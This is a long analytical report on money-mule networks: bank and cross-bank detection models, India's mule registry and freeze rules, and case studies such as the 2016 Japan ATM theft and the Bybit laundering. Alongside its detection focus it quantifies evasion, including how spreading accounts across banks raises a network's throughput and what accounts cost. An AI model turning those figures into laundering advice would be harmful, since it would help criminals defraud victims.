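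The flag date was also the day the investigation ended, so the test measures whether a model can identify a mule a day before investigators do. That may be long after most of the money has gone, since half the mules had already made or received at least about 1,200 payments by their cut-off. Westmore and Owen found that money rarely stays in a mule account for more than a day, and UK Finance's *Mule risk moving inwards* cites their finding in urging banks to act on early signals.

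### A score for splitting patterns

An investigator can't easily check why a graph model flagged an account. Deprez and colleagues designed a simpler score, GARG-AML, which measures how closely the payments around an account resemble smurfing in the loose sense. They look for one account paying several mules, who all pay the same destination.

The basic version ignores the direction of payments. It looks at the accounts one step away, which would be the mules, and those two steps away, which would include the destination. With a single destination, the formula is:

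score = (share of possible mule–destination links that exist) − (share of possible mule–mule links that exist)

If A pays three mules, B, C and D, and all three pay E, every possible link to the destination exists and the mules have no links to each other, so A scores 1 − 0 = 1. If B also pays C, one of the three possible links between mules exists, and the score falls to 0.67. An ordinary customer might pay three people who each pay someone different, so only three of the nine possible links between the two layers would exist, for a score of 0.33. With several destinations, the formula also subtracts for links among them. The lowest possible score is −1.

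Deprez and colleagues added smurfing rings to artificial networks in three ways. The table shows the chance that a method ranked a random member of a ring above a random other account. Guessing would score 50%. The second method is a decision tree that also uses the scores of neighbouring accounts.

| How the ring joined the network | Score alone | With decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| No links to other accounts | 87.5% | 97.5% |
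| New mule accounts between existing customers | 75.5% | 93.6% |
| Existing customers became the mules | 40.5% | 73.8% |

Isolated rings were easy to find, but the score alone did worse than guessing when existing customers became mules, probably because their ordinary payments blurred the pattern. A recruiter who rents an account in daily use gets the same cover from its ordinary payments. An account that someone opened only to sell, like those in the Mumbai case, is closer to the middle row.

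On a larger simulated dataset from IBM, a general graph model called GraphSAGE did much better than the score. It ranked an account where more than a tenth of the payments were laundering above another account 97% of the time, compared with 61% for the score alone. The score improved to 82% when it only had to find accounts used almost entirely for laundering. The score also ignores amounts and dates, and assumes a single layer of mules.

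A bigger problem is that the score depends on payments between other people's accounts, and a bank sees a payment only if one of its own customers is involved. In a simulation of this limit, a single bank saw on average 7% of the network within two steps of its customers, and the score stopped working reliably. Pooling the data of the 50 largest simulated banks raised the figure to 42% and restored the score's modest performance. Projects Aurora and Hertha have tested detection with data that spans multiple banks.

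### A detector in live use

OCBC's detector is a tree model that uses only the bank's own data. It scores customers on about 280 features, including how often money passes straight through an account and how many connected customers the bank has already reported as suspicious. During its first month in use, analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. If the analysts checked every alert, the number of confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269.

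The 89% figure may be a little high, because analysts read a language model's explanation of each alert, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge could influence the analysts' judgement. In tests, the language models sometimes exaggerated a feature's contribution to the score, occasionally by a factor of ten. The result also comes from one month at one bank. Still, it is stronger evidence than a simulation, because people investigated real customers and reached a decision on each.

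The detector depended little on links between customers. Zhang and colleagues classed its fifteen most influential features as customer details or payment patterns. The top three were the customer's age, the number of accounts they had opened and how recently they had opened one. A detector like this can catch many mules, but it would catch about the same share of accounts in a network of a thousand as in a network of ten.

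Analysts also found alerts useful on accounts that had moved little money. They could watch such an account for a few weeks, and many of these accounts began suspicious activity in that time. An early alert could hurt a network more than a late one, since the bank might close the account before the network has earned back what it paid for it.

### When most alerts are wrong

False alarms are a common complaint about bank monitoring, and *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) describes how they overwhelm compliance teams. Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when mules are rare.

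Mules made up 2.6% of the Indian accounts, but they are probably a much smaller share of a typical bank's customers. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, put the share at up to 0.3% in the first half of 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attack methods using hybrid bots enable criminals to open mule accounts*. At 0.3%, a bank with 10 million accounts would have 30,000 mule accounts. With the same error rates as in the Indian test, the main graph model would catch about 27,000 of them. It would also flag 0.5% of the other 9.97 million accounts, or about 50,000 legitimate accounts, so only about one alert in three would be correct.

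| Mules as a share of 10 million accounts | Mules caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 234,900 | 48,200 | 83% |
| 0.3% | 27,100 | 49,400 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |

Few banks could check 76,500 alerts in time. OCBC's model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, but its three analysts can review only about 100. At their pace, a bank would need about 2,300 analysts to check all the alerts in a week. A team of 44 could do it in a year, but by then most of the mule accounts would probably have closed.

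A bank can instead raise the threshold and check only the accounts with the highest scores, where the tree models did well. Of XGBoost's first hundred alerts, 99 were mules. At the same rates, a bank with 10 million accounts and 30,000 mules would catch about 8,000 mules with about 700 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alerts would be right. Eight of the main graph model's first hundred alerts were false, and at those rates the same bank would catch about 7,400 mules with about 5,800 false alarms.

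The XGBoost estimate is fragile because it depends on a single false alarm. If there had been five false alarms in the first hundred, only about two-thirds of the larger bank's alerts would be right. The comparison still suggests that a bank with few investigators has to accept a recall much lower than 90%. In this example, the bank would catch about a quarter of its mules, and a network would keep the rest of its accounts unless the bank used the ones it caught to find them.

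### What one flag costs the network

Suppose a network has 100 accounts, and each account has a 5% chance of being flagged by the bank each day. This is close to the 4% daily risk of closure that CYBERA's data imply. If the network loses only the flagged account each time, about 60 accounts remain after ten days, because 0.95^10 is 0.60. If one flag exposes every account, the network survives a day only if the bank flags none of the 100. The chance of that is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

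The table adds an intermediate case, in which the accounts form ten separate groups of ten and a flag exposes one group. The table assumes that the bank closes exposed accounts at the end of the day and that each account can send $5,000 a day. It also assumes that each account costs $1,580, the highest price police reported for a current account in Indore. The break-even margin is again the share the operator must keep to pay for the accounts.

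| One flag exposes | Average left after 1 day | After 10 days | Total account-days | Break-even margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that account | 95 | 60 | 2,000 | 1.6% |
| Its group of ten | 60 | 0.6 | 249 | 13% |
| All 100 accounts | 0.6 | 0 | 101 | 31% |

Full exposure cuts what the network can move over its lifetime from $10 million to about $500,000, but the network can still send all of that on the first day, before the bank acts. Finding links at the end of the day therefore doesn't stop a group that needs each account only once. It forces the group to buy a new set of accounts every day, and whether it can afford that depends on the price. At $160 per savings account, the lowest price in the Indore reports, the break-even margin under full exposure would be only about 3%.

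Real networks probably fall between these extremes. In *Clue-Guided Money Laundering Group Discovery*, Wang and Cao (2026) used simulated bank data to test how much of a laundering group an investigator could recover from a few clues. They started from one well-connected member and followed its payments, reaching a third of the group within one step and 79% within two.

A two-step search also brings in many innocent accounts. In a further test, the search area averaged about 2,300 accounts, of which only 16 were members still to be found. Wang and Cao's method cut this to a list of 37 accounts on average. It found about a third of the missing members, but about 70% of the accounts it picked were innocent. Feedback from an investigator improved the results for the first few rounds, but then the search spread too far and the results got worse.

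These figures could overstate or understate what a bank would find. The simulation counted accounts as a group only if laundering payments connected them, so it left out accounts that share a controller but never pay each other. But a bank may have addresses and device records that reveal such accounts. The Delhi network was almost fully exposed, but police found the other accounts through arrests and a raid, not through a bank's software.

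Whether a larger network is easier to find depends on how the number of links grows. Suppose a flag on one account has a one-in-ten chance of exposing each other account in the network. About 91% of the accounts survive the first day in a network of ten, 58% in a network of 100, and fewer than 1% in a network of 1,000. But if the accounts are linked only within separate groups of ten, and a flag exposes the whole group, 60% survive the first day whether the network has ten accounts or 1,000.

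A controller who runs every account from the same few devices is in the first position, and one who rents accounts from many unconnected recruiters is closer to the second. The second controller still has to bring the money together, and the shared destination links the groups again, though that link can be hard to see. *SALT-GNN* (2026) explains that a suspicious payment is harder to detect in an account that receives many normal ones. A busy company, such as the gold firm in the Turkish case, could therefore hide where a large network collects its money.

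### Undiscovered rings and new tactics

Detectors learn from the mules that investigators have already caught. Ahmad and Deodhar counted every account without a confirmed mule label as normal, so their model learned to treat any undiscovered ring as normal too. This may make a network that has escaped notice for years harder to find, because its accounts are among the model's examples of normal behaviour.

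Nobody knows how many mule accounts go undetected. BioCatch has estimated that banks know of only about one mule account in ten, according to the Indian financial-technology company FinBox. If that is right, a detector that finds 90% of the known mules but none of the others finds only 9% of all mules. A test can also understate a detector's accuracy, since some of the 68 false alarms in the Indian test may have been real mules whom nobody had caught. In a test on past cases, OCBC's model found 82% of the mules among customers whom somebody had reviewed, but that figure leaves out any mules among the rest.

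Criminals also change their behaviour. Deprez and colleagues note that rules are easy to get around once someone works out the logic behind them. A model that combines hundreds of features is harder to work out, but its training data go out of date. The Indian test provides little evidence about this, because Ahmad and Deodhar split the accounts at random, not by date. Members of the same ring may even have been in both the training and test sets. OCBC ran a tougher test, training its model on data that ended eight weeks before each test week. About 91% of the alerts were right, so the model evidently still worked after two months of change, though a longer delay might reduce its accuracy more.

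Banks also have to use the detection tools. India's central bank announced MuleHunter, a tool for detecting mule accounts, in December 2024. In April 2026 the country's financial services secretary was still urging banks to adopt it, according to Rediff's *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (2026).

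## Detection and freezing across many banks

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) takes a third view, that whether mule networks scale depends on how much of the network any one observer can see. A bank that monitors only its own customers sees only part of a network, and a group can make that part smaller by using more banks. On this view, large networks escape detection mainly because banks look for them separately.

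### What one bank can see

Suppose a fraud victim pays a mule at one bank. That mule pays a second mule at another bank, who withdraws the money as cash. The first bank sees the money arrive and leave, and has the second mule's account number but none of that account's history. The second bank sees a transfer from another bank's customer, followed by a cash withdrawal, but doesn't know the money came from a fraud. Neither bank can check whether the two mules share a phone or an address.

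The 100-account network from the previous section gives a rough idea of what a group gains from this. Each account again has a 5% chance of being flagged each day. Suppose every bank links its own customers perfectly, so when it flags one account, it closes all the network's accounts at that bank at the end of the day, but it doesn't tell any other bank.

| Banks used | Accounts at each bank | Pairs of accounts that share a bank | Total account-days |
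|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 101 |
| 2 | 50 | 49% | 108 |
| 5 | 20 | 19% | 156 |
| 10 | 10 | 9% | 249 |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 442 |

A mule network gains little by spreading its accounts across two banks instead of one. With 20 banks, the total it can move rises from about $500,000 to $2.2 million, assuming each account sends $5,000 a day. If those 20 banks shared all their information with one another, the total would fall back to $500,000.

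The real gain could be larger, because a bank with only five of the accounts also has fewer clues that would lead it to flag the first one. But each extra bank runs its own identity check, some stricter than others. Da Ying Sze still put nearly three-quarters of his cash through TD, the most permissive bank he found.

### Project Aurora

In Project Aurora, BIS tested the value of monitoring payments across many banks. Its researchers simulated payments between people and businesses in several countries and hid laundering schemes among them. In one type of scheme, money started in a single account, spread through layers with more and more accounts, and then converged on a single endpoint. The simulation removed a little money at each layer to represent the mules' pay. No scheme lasted longer than 14 days.

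The researchers compared a set of rules with four machine-learning models. They tested each method on one bank's payments, one country's payments, and the payments of all the countries together. Rules applied within single banks found at most 25% of the launderers, while a graph model using payments from all the countries found about 80%.

That comparison changes both the detection method and the range of data it uses. Within single banks, machine learning already found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did, so nearly half of the improvement came from better software, which a bank could install without sharing data.

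False alarms followed a similar pattern. Most of the models trained on labelled examples raised about 40% fewer false alarms than the rules when each bank worked alone, and about 75% fewer with a national view. Some of the models improved further with a cross-border view.

BIS got its best results by combining encrypted or otherwise disguised data from several countries in one system, but acknowledged that real countries would face complex legal obstacles to doing this. An alternative is federated learning, in which each country trains a shared model on its own data and shares what the model has learned but not the payment data. BIS warned that this might find fewer launderers.

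### Project Hertha

*Project Hertha*, a later experiment by the BIS Innovation Hub with the Bank of England, found a much smaller benefit. It tested whether the operator of a national payment system could help banks by looking for suspicious patterns across all of them. The artificial data covered 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year, with 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types.

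Each bank had full records of its own customers across every payment method. The operator saw every payment between the banks, but only its time, amount, purpose, and coded identifiers for the sender and recipient. The researchers trained models on seven types of scheme and held back the other three to test the models on unfamiliar schemes.

| Share of illicit accounts found | Familiar schemes | Unfamiliar schemes | All |
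|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

With the payment system's help, banks found 12% more illicit accounts than they did alone. That amounts to five more out of every hundred illicit accounts. The improvement on unfamiliar schemes was 26%.

The help was most valuable for schemes that used many accounts at many banks, including fan-out and one kind of fan-in. It doubled detection accuracy for some schemes but did little for those that used few accounts or mixed cash with transfers. Although the average gain was small, this supports the BIS view about the networks that matter most here.

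Banks also had to learn when to trust the operator's scores. A bank that relied entirely on them would have done worse than with its own monitoring. Banks got the best results when they fed the scores into their own models and checked them against past investigations.

### Why the second gain was smaller

The two projects used different baselines. Aurora's 25% baseline came from simple rules, while Hertha gave banks and the payment system equivalent machine-learning models. Hertha's comparison therefore excluded most of the gain from better software and measured what the extra data added.

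Hertha's banks also started with a better view of each scheme. The data had only eight banks, so each would have held a sizeable share of any scheme's accounts. In the simulation by Deprez and colleagues, a single bank saw on average 7% of the network around its customers. Hertha covered one country, while Aurora covered several, where a national authority misses much of each scheme. Nobody has run both experiments on the same data, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed.

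Aurora is the better guide to what a bank that still uses rules could gain from new software and shared data together. Hertha's modest figure is probably closer to what a bank with a good model, such as OCBC, could gain.

Neither project can show how well the method would work on real criminals. The researchers designed the laundering schemes with help from experts and published reports, so the data leave out any scheme they didn't think of. The simulated criminals also don't change banks or slow down when a detector improves. Aurora assumed complete records in a standard format and laundering patterns that stay the same over time. Hertha had no business accounts, so its results don't cover networks of shell companies like the Turkish one.

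Simulations also provide a correct label for every account, which real banks lack. When Hertha removed the labels and looked only for unusual behaviour, the payment system found 6% of illicit accounts instead of 39%, and more than nine in ten of its alerts were wrong. A real system would need banks to report which accounts turned out to be mules. BIS began a second phase of Aurora to run real-world tests, and in July 2025 it was still asking for case studies.

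### India's shared list of mule accounts

India has gone further than most countries in sharing information between banks. The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre launched its Suspect Registry in September 2024. Banks use it to spot fraud, refuse risky new customers and freeze accounts, according to Chambers' *Financial Crime 2026* (2026).

The registry now holds more than the two million accounts reported in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*. NDTV's *Centre blocks over 3,700 apps to curb cyber fraud* reports that a minister told parliament that by 30 June 2026 the centre had shared 3.2 million mule accounts and participants had declined transactions worth Rs 25,698 crore ($2.7 billion).

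The declined total had grown fast. In March the government put it at Rs 9,518 crore, with 2.7 million accounts shared, according to News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026). If those figures ran to the end of January, as another figure in the same reply did, banks declined some Rs 16,000 crore in the next five months. The monthly rate was then more than five times what it had been, although the list of accounts grew by less than a fifth. More banks may have started checking the list, or the government may have changed how it counts.

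Either way, the total value of declined payments overstates the losses prevented. Indians lost about Rs 22,500 crore to cybercrime in all of 2025, so the registry is unlikely to have prevented losses of nearly three-quarters of that sum in five months. A fraudster who tries three listed accounts before finding an unlisted one adds to the total three times and still gets the money. Some of the declined payments may also have been legitimate.

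The registry lists accounts that received stolen money directly from victims. Unless somebody traces the money further, a network can lose these accounts and keep the ones that receive the money next. Banks declined an average of about Rs 80,000 ($840) in transactions per listed account, compared with Rs 10 lakh (Rs 1 million) in reported fraud per account holder in Indore. Perhaps many accounts had received most of their stolen money before they were listed.

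India's other main tool, MuleHunter.AI, looks for mule accounts that nobody has reported yet. The central bank's innovation arm developed the tool, which gives each account a risk score based on payments, customer details and what the system has learned from other banks. It was live in 26 banks in March 2026, according to TaxGuru's *AI Tool Launched to Detect Mule Accounts Used in Cyber Fraud* (2026), and 29 had adopted it by late July, according to TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026).

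The government has given little evidence of how well detection and freezing work. When a member of parliament asked in March how many mule accounts the authorities had found and frozen in three years, the minister's written answer contained no number. In the same answer, the minister confirmed that police had arrested eight current and former employees of RBL Bank in Surat for allegedly helping to supply mule accounts. Dishonest employees can keep supplying new accounts even if a model later flags the earlier ones.

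In May 2026 the crime centre agreed to feed the registry's data into MuleHunter.AI, according to The Hitavada's *MoU signed to curb mule accounts*. That data could supply the confirmed cases that Hertha's models needed. Seven banks are also sharing data in a pilot called the Digital Payments Intelligence Platform, which trains models to flag unusual payments. The pilot is closer than the registry to what BIS tested, because banks can use pooled payment data to find a ring before anyone has caught a member, instead of relying on a list of accounts that other banks have already caught.

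### Sharing rules elsewhere

In 2020 five Dutch banks founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, which searched their combined business payment data for signs of money laundering after disguising customers' identities. The Dutch privacy regulator objected to plans for broader monitoring and compared them to mass surveillance. In 2024 the EU adopted an anti-money-laundering regulation that lets banks share information about higher-risk customers but leaves little room for pooling everyone's payment data. The banks began winding down the joint monitoring that year, although the regulation doesn't take effect until July 2027.

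The EU's approach protects the privacy of ordinary customers, but it requires a bank to have some suspicion before it shares information. A network carefully spread across banks is hard to detect because no single bank has enough evidence to suspect the network's accounts.

Singapore also restricts when banks can share customer information. Its central bank launched COSMIC, a platform for such sharing, in April 2024 with six large banks, including OCBC. A bank may ask or warn another about a customer only once the customer's behaviour raises enough red flags. COSMIC initially focused on the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. It is better suited to investigating shell companies than to finding hundreds of students who have rented out their accounts.

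Britain relies more on sharing confirmed cases. The National Fraud Database, to which firms report such cases, received over 39,000 suspected mule accounts in 2022, according to *Proceeds of fraud* (2023), a review by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. Most of the firms in the review checked new customers against the database, which makes it harder for a known mule to open an account elsewhere. Since January 2024, British law has also given banks more protection from legal claims when they share customer information to prevent economic crime.

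The FCA found that the weak point was often how slowly banks acted. Some did not report mule accounts promptly, which delayed the warning to others, and some were slow to respond when another firm told them they had received stolen money. It also found several failings unrelated to information sharing. Some firms accepted multiple customers who used the same device for no clear reason, and some monitored outgoing payments but not incoming ones.

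American banks have been less sure of what the law allows. In June 2026 FinCEN clarified that they can share fraud data in real time (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, welcomed this but wanted Congress to write the protection into law. Until Congress does so, banks that worry about lawsuits may share little.

### Can a freeze catch the money?

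Finding a mule account recovers money only if the money is still there. Based on the Lloyds data on known mules, a freeze one hour after the money arrived would have caught at most 47% of it, and a freeze after a day would have caught less than 15%.

Indian results are close to the one-day figure. From 2021 to 2025, victims reported losing Rs 55,050 crore ($5.8 billion) to online financial fraud, and the authorities blocked Rs 8,189 crore of it, also about 15%, from moving further (Ranjan, 2026, *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021*). The match with Lloyds may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if many victims complain a day or more after paying.

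India's 15% is far higher than the global estimates of under 1% for seized criminal money, but the two are not directly comparable, because the Indian figure covers only reported fraud and includes blocked money that victims may not have got back. Apraj reports in *Mumbai Police Help 6,096 Cyber Fraud Victims Recover ₹3.97 Crore* that police in Mumbai blocked Rs 18.27 crore ($1.9 million) in two months and found most of it eligible for refunds, but had returned only Rs 3.97 crore. The rest of the approved money was still on its way to the victims.

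Banks that pursue money one account at a time fall further behind with each step. If money spends 15 minutes in each account and each bank takes an hour to act on the previous bank's warning, the money has moved four times before the first bank acts and eight times before the second does. The banks catch up only if the money stops moving, and by then someone may have withdrawn it as cash.

With a shared list, the victim's bank can refuse to send a payment to a listed account, so nobody has to chase the money afterwards. The list's value depends on how quickly banks add new accounts. If a typical mule account lasted 24 days, as CYBERA's data suggested, listing it on the second day would prevent most of its use, while listing it after three weeks would prevent almost none. Even a fast list does little against a group that can afford new accounts every day.

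A bank can also hold a payment before it leaves the mule's account. This needs no cooperation from other banks, but the bank must act on a suspicion within minutes, with little time to check it.

### Freezes that hit innocent customers

Even with the payment system's help, Hertha's banks would have frozen many innocent people's accounts. About 1% of accounts were illicit and each method flagged 1% of accounts, so finding 49% of the illicit ones meant that about half the flags were wrong. In a country with 1.8 million accounts, freezing every flagged account would block 18,000, of which about 9,000 would belong to innocent customers.

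The operator could be far more accurate if it flagged fewer accounts. Only 5% of the 500 accounts it ranked riskiest were innocent, but a system that acts on so few accounts misses most of the mules.

Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. If one bank wrongly flags a customer, they can usually open an account elsewhere, but a customer wrongly put on a national list may not be able to. If 1% of the accounts on India's registry were there by mistake, that would be 32,000 accounts.

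Innocent people can also lose access to their money after an accurate trace. The mules in the Lloyds data spent some of the money on food and taxis, so tracing it would soon lead to a restaurant or a driver. By September 2025, banks and police in Thailand had frozen accounts that received money traced to scams, including those of shopkeepers who had only sold something to a customer paying with that money. Other shops stopped accepting bank transfers, and the authorities moved towards holding only the disputed sum.

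That change protects a shopkeeper from losing access to a month's takings over one suspicious sale. It also means a mule who receives several stolen payments may keep using the account until somebody reports the next one.

India's central bank issued rules on freezes on 27 November 2026, after the Supreme Court ordered it to set a standard procedure. The rules let banks block money from leaving an account they consider "highly suspicious" and require them to notify the customer promptly, according to Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026). They take effect by 1 July 2027.

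According to *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (Gupta, 2026), the customer has seven days to explain, and the bank then has seven days to decide whether to keep the hold. If the bank keeps it or receives no explanation, it must report the case to the police. If no valid legal order to continue the hold arrives within 30 days and the bank's own checks have satisfied it, the bank must lift the hold on the 31st day. An earlier draft would have allowed 60 days.

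A senior employee must approve each hold, and the central bank warned against blocking whole accounts mechanically. These steps should prevent some mistakes, but money can leave a mule account in three minutes. Gupta points out that a small co-operative bank can't keep a fraud team on duty around the clock as a large bank can, and doubts that all such banks have the capacity to use the new power fairly. They may freeze too many accounts to be safe, or approve holds only after the money has gone.

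## Whether money split among many accounts can be used

Money that is never frozen is still awkward to use while it is spread across hundreds of small balances. Its owner can combine it for a large purchase or spend it in small amounts.

### Gathering the money or spending it in pieces

A group that splits money among many accounts has to bring it back together to make a large purchase. Suppose the group wants to buy a $400,000 house with money from 80 accounts that can each send $5,000 a day. If every account pays the seller directly, the seller gets 80 payments from strangers, which would alarm most sellers. If the accounts pay a single buyer first, the buyer's bank sees 80 payments arrive and one large payment leave, and the buyer needs an account with a much higher limit than the other 80.

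Launderers can gather the money through a busy company, like the Turkish network's gold firm, or a permissive bank, like the one Da Ying Sze found. But a group that does this depends on that one company or bank, however many accounts it used earlier.

Spending the money in pieces avoids that problem but only works for things bought in small amounts, such as food, fuel, labour and some online services. One person could live comfortably this way, but spending $10 million at $50 a purchase would take 200,000 purchases. An organisation with many small bills, such as a scam centre that pays hundreds of workers, could spend far more.

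### Fourteen thousand withdrawals in Japan

On 15 May 2016, thieves took ¥1.4 billion ($12.7 million) from cash machines in Tokyo and 16 other Japanese prefectures between 5 and 8 a.m. According to Vending Times (2016), they made about 14,000 withdrawals at about 1,400 machines, each for the maximum of ¥100,000 (about $900). Mail & Guardian's *Standard Bank scam* (2016) reports that they used counterfeit cards carrying the data of 1,600 customers of South Africa's Standard Bank. The police thought more than 100 people might have taken part.

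With a crew of exactly 100, each person would have made 140 withdrawals and collected ¥14 million, or $127,000. They would each have had to make one withdrawal every 77 seconds for three hours, including travel between shops. Each person would have had 16 cards and taken about $7,900 from each card in nearly nine withdrawals.

The crew and the theft may have been larger. TechCentral reported that Standard Bank expected to lose 300 million rand, about $19 million, which is 50% more than the yen total. Either the first count missed some withdrawals or the bank included other costs.

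The thieves got around a limit on each withdrawal, but they could not have stolen more just by copying more cards. To take $1 billion in the same three hours at the same pace, they would have needed about 7,900 people and 110,000 machines, as well as 126,000 cards. Few machines in Japan were suitable. Lincoln Daily News reported that the convenience-store machines belonged mostly to Seven Bank, one of only two Japanese banks that accepted foreign cards. A security consultant quoted there thought the thieves had guessed that fraud software would not automatically block withdrawals in a low-risk country. Banks would also have known what to look for in a second attempt.

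### Cards without limits

In two earlier thefts, hackers effectively eliminated the withdrawal limits on prepaid debit cards before anyone withdrew cash. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York described the method in *Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted*. The hackers spent months breaking into companies that process the cards, where they also raised the card balances. They then sent the card data to teams around the world, who withdrew cash until the cards stopped working. Criminals called this an "unlimited operation".

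The first theft, in December 2012, took about $5 million in 4,500 withdrawals. The second, in February 2013, took about $40 million in 36,000 withdrawals over some ten hours. The average withdrawal was about $1,100 both times, only slightly more than in Japan. The second theft was larger because the teams made eight times as many withdrawals.

The figures for New York allow a rough comparison per person. Prosecutors charged eight people there, although others also took part.

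| | People | Withdrawals each | Money each | Time between withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, December 2012 | 8 | 94 | $50,000 | 93 seconds |
| New York, February 2013 | 8 | 375 | $300,000 | 100 seconds |
| Japan, May 2016 | 100 | 140 | $127,000 | 77 seconds |

These are upper estimates of what each person withdrew, because all three headcounts are probably too low. Removing the card limits doesn't seem to have sped up withdrawals. The February team collected about $29,000 per person per hour, compared with $42,000 in Japan. Without card limits a team needs fewer cards, but someone still has to stand at a machine that dispenses a modest sum at a time.

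Warner, a security researcher, questioned whether the Japanese theft was also an unlimited operation. It probably was not, because a gang whose cards had no limits would hardly have needed 16 per person.

The 2013 theft ended when the cards stopped working. To repeat it, the hackers would have had to break into another card processor and assemble teams again. By the time prosecutors announced the charges, seven of the eight people in the New York case were under arrest and the eighth, the alleged leader, had reportedly been murdered in the Dominican Republic.

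The New York team took out $2.8 million in cash through thousands of small withdrawals, then gathered some of it into a few large transactions and possessions that investigators could find. Prosecutors alleged that someone deposited 7,491 $20 bills at a Miami bank branch in a single transaction, worth nearly $150,000, or about 15 times the reporting threshold. Members also spent $250,000 on a Mercedes and a Porsche. The government seized the Mercedes, two Rolex watches and hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash and bank accounts, and was in the process of seizing the Porsche.

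### Bybit and wallets without limits

Thieves who steal cryptocurrency don't need people to withdraw cash from machines. McGrath (2025) reported in *Bybit just suffered the biggest attack in crypto history* that hackers took nearly $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 from Bybit, then the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. According to the values listed in *RiskTagger* (2025), about three-quarters of the stolen funds were ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and most of the rest were tokens tied to ether.

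Wallets need no identity check, and the network doesn't limit how much each one can send. The thieves spread the money across many intermediate wallets and then moved it to other blockchains, according to *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (2026). Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that by 4 March they had converted 83% of it into bitcoin, held in 6,954 wallets, ForkLog reported. That was about $1 billion in 11 days, or an average of $144,000 per wallet. Moving that much in the same time through bank accounts limited to $5,000 a day each would have taken more than 18,000 accounts.

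The thieves had no limit to evade, so they presumably split the money to make it harder to trace. This mostly failed because blockchains are public, and investigators can follow a payment from wallet to wallet without asking a bank for records. *LOCARD* (2026), a study of blockchain tracing, found a surge of conversions from ether to bitcoin on 1–3 March and groups of wallets funded by the same earlier wallets. Zhou's figures show how much of the money his company could still trace.

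| | 4 March 2025 | 21 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 77% | 68.6% |
| No longer traceable | 20% | 27.6% |
| Frozen | 3% | 3.8% |

The April figures come from a later ForkLog report. Although the money was much easier to trace than to stop, roughly $106 million became untraceable in those seven weeks, while about $12 million more was frozen.

Zhou had warned in March that the next weeks were critical, because the thieves would try to turn the coins into ordinary money through exchanges and private brokers. This step took longer than the conversion into bitcoin. MSMT, a team of governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, reported that the thieves had cashed out all the Bybit funds by September 2025, presumably except for what others had frozen. If they needed until September, they cashed out about $7 million a day, compared with about $90 million a day when they converted the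 funds into bitcoin. But they may have finished sooner or slowed down by choice.

Thieves can open cryptocurrency wallets without identity checks, but they face those checks when they cash out. MSMT describes North Korea as highly reliant on brokers, mostly in China, who take the cryptocurrency, keep a cut and pay out ordinary money. The payment often goes into Chinese bank accounts that North Koreans control but that are in other people's names, much like mule accounts. A theft that began with thousands of free wallets therefore still depends on a few trusted intermediaries.

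Investigators can also find stolen money by dealing with those intermediaries. Chowdhary (2026), in *ZachXBT Spent $350K Undercover to Trap Lazarus Launderers*, reports that the blockchain investigator ZachXBT put up about $350,000 to pose as a client of a laundering ring linked to North Korea. This exposed a group of wallets connected to more than $12 million of the Bybit money and led to a freeze of about $442,000. The amount frozen was small compared with the $1.5 billion stolen, but getting to know the launderers made it possible without following every wallet.

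### The narrowest step

Splitting money increases how much can enter a network, but the amount its owner can use depends on the narrowest step afterwards:

usable money per day = the smallest of what the accounts can send, what people can collect, what brokers can exchange and what sellers will accept

A group can skip the cash or broker step if it doesn't need it. Suppose 1,000 accounts can send $5 million a day, but the group's brokers can exchange only $1 million. The group can use $1 million a day, and the other $4 million piles up. Doubling the accounts would only increase the daily pile-up to $9 million. In Japan, giving each person 32 cards instead of 16 would have helped little if each was already making a withdrawal every 77 seconds.

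A theft from Munchables, a blockchain game, shows how limits at a later step can hold up stolen money. MSMT reports that the thieves, North Korean IT workers, tried to move the stolen ether to another blockchain. The faster services allowed at most 3 ether per transfer because they had limited funds, and the slower route had no such cap but required a 14-day wait. The thieves eventually returned the money. More wallets would have helped only until the services ran short of funds. MSMT also thinks the thieves were poorly prepared, so a more experienced group might have avoided the problem.

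The main objection to this argument is that criminals can also widen a narrow step, by hiring more people to collect cash or finding more brokers. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. They used nearly 1,800 wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier. At that rate, about $44 million a day, they would handle the entire amount stolen from Bybit in 34 days. Brokers may have slowed the thieves down, but these networks were large enough to absorb the money eventually.

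Finding more brokers is still harder than creating more wallets. A new wallet is free and requires no trust, while a broker needs ordinary money to pay out and a client willing to hand over millions in stolen coins. But a thief who can wait needs fewer brokers, because having few brokers limits how much the thief can exchange per day, not the total.

### What waiting costs

At the 4% daily risk of closure implied by CYBERA's data, money left in an account for ten days has about a one-in-three chance of getting stuck there when the account is closed. A mule network with too few ways to use its money therefore loses much of what it collects. Adding accounts to receive money puts more money at risk without increasing how much the network can get out.

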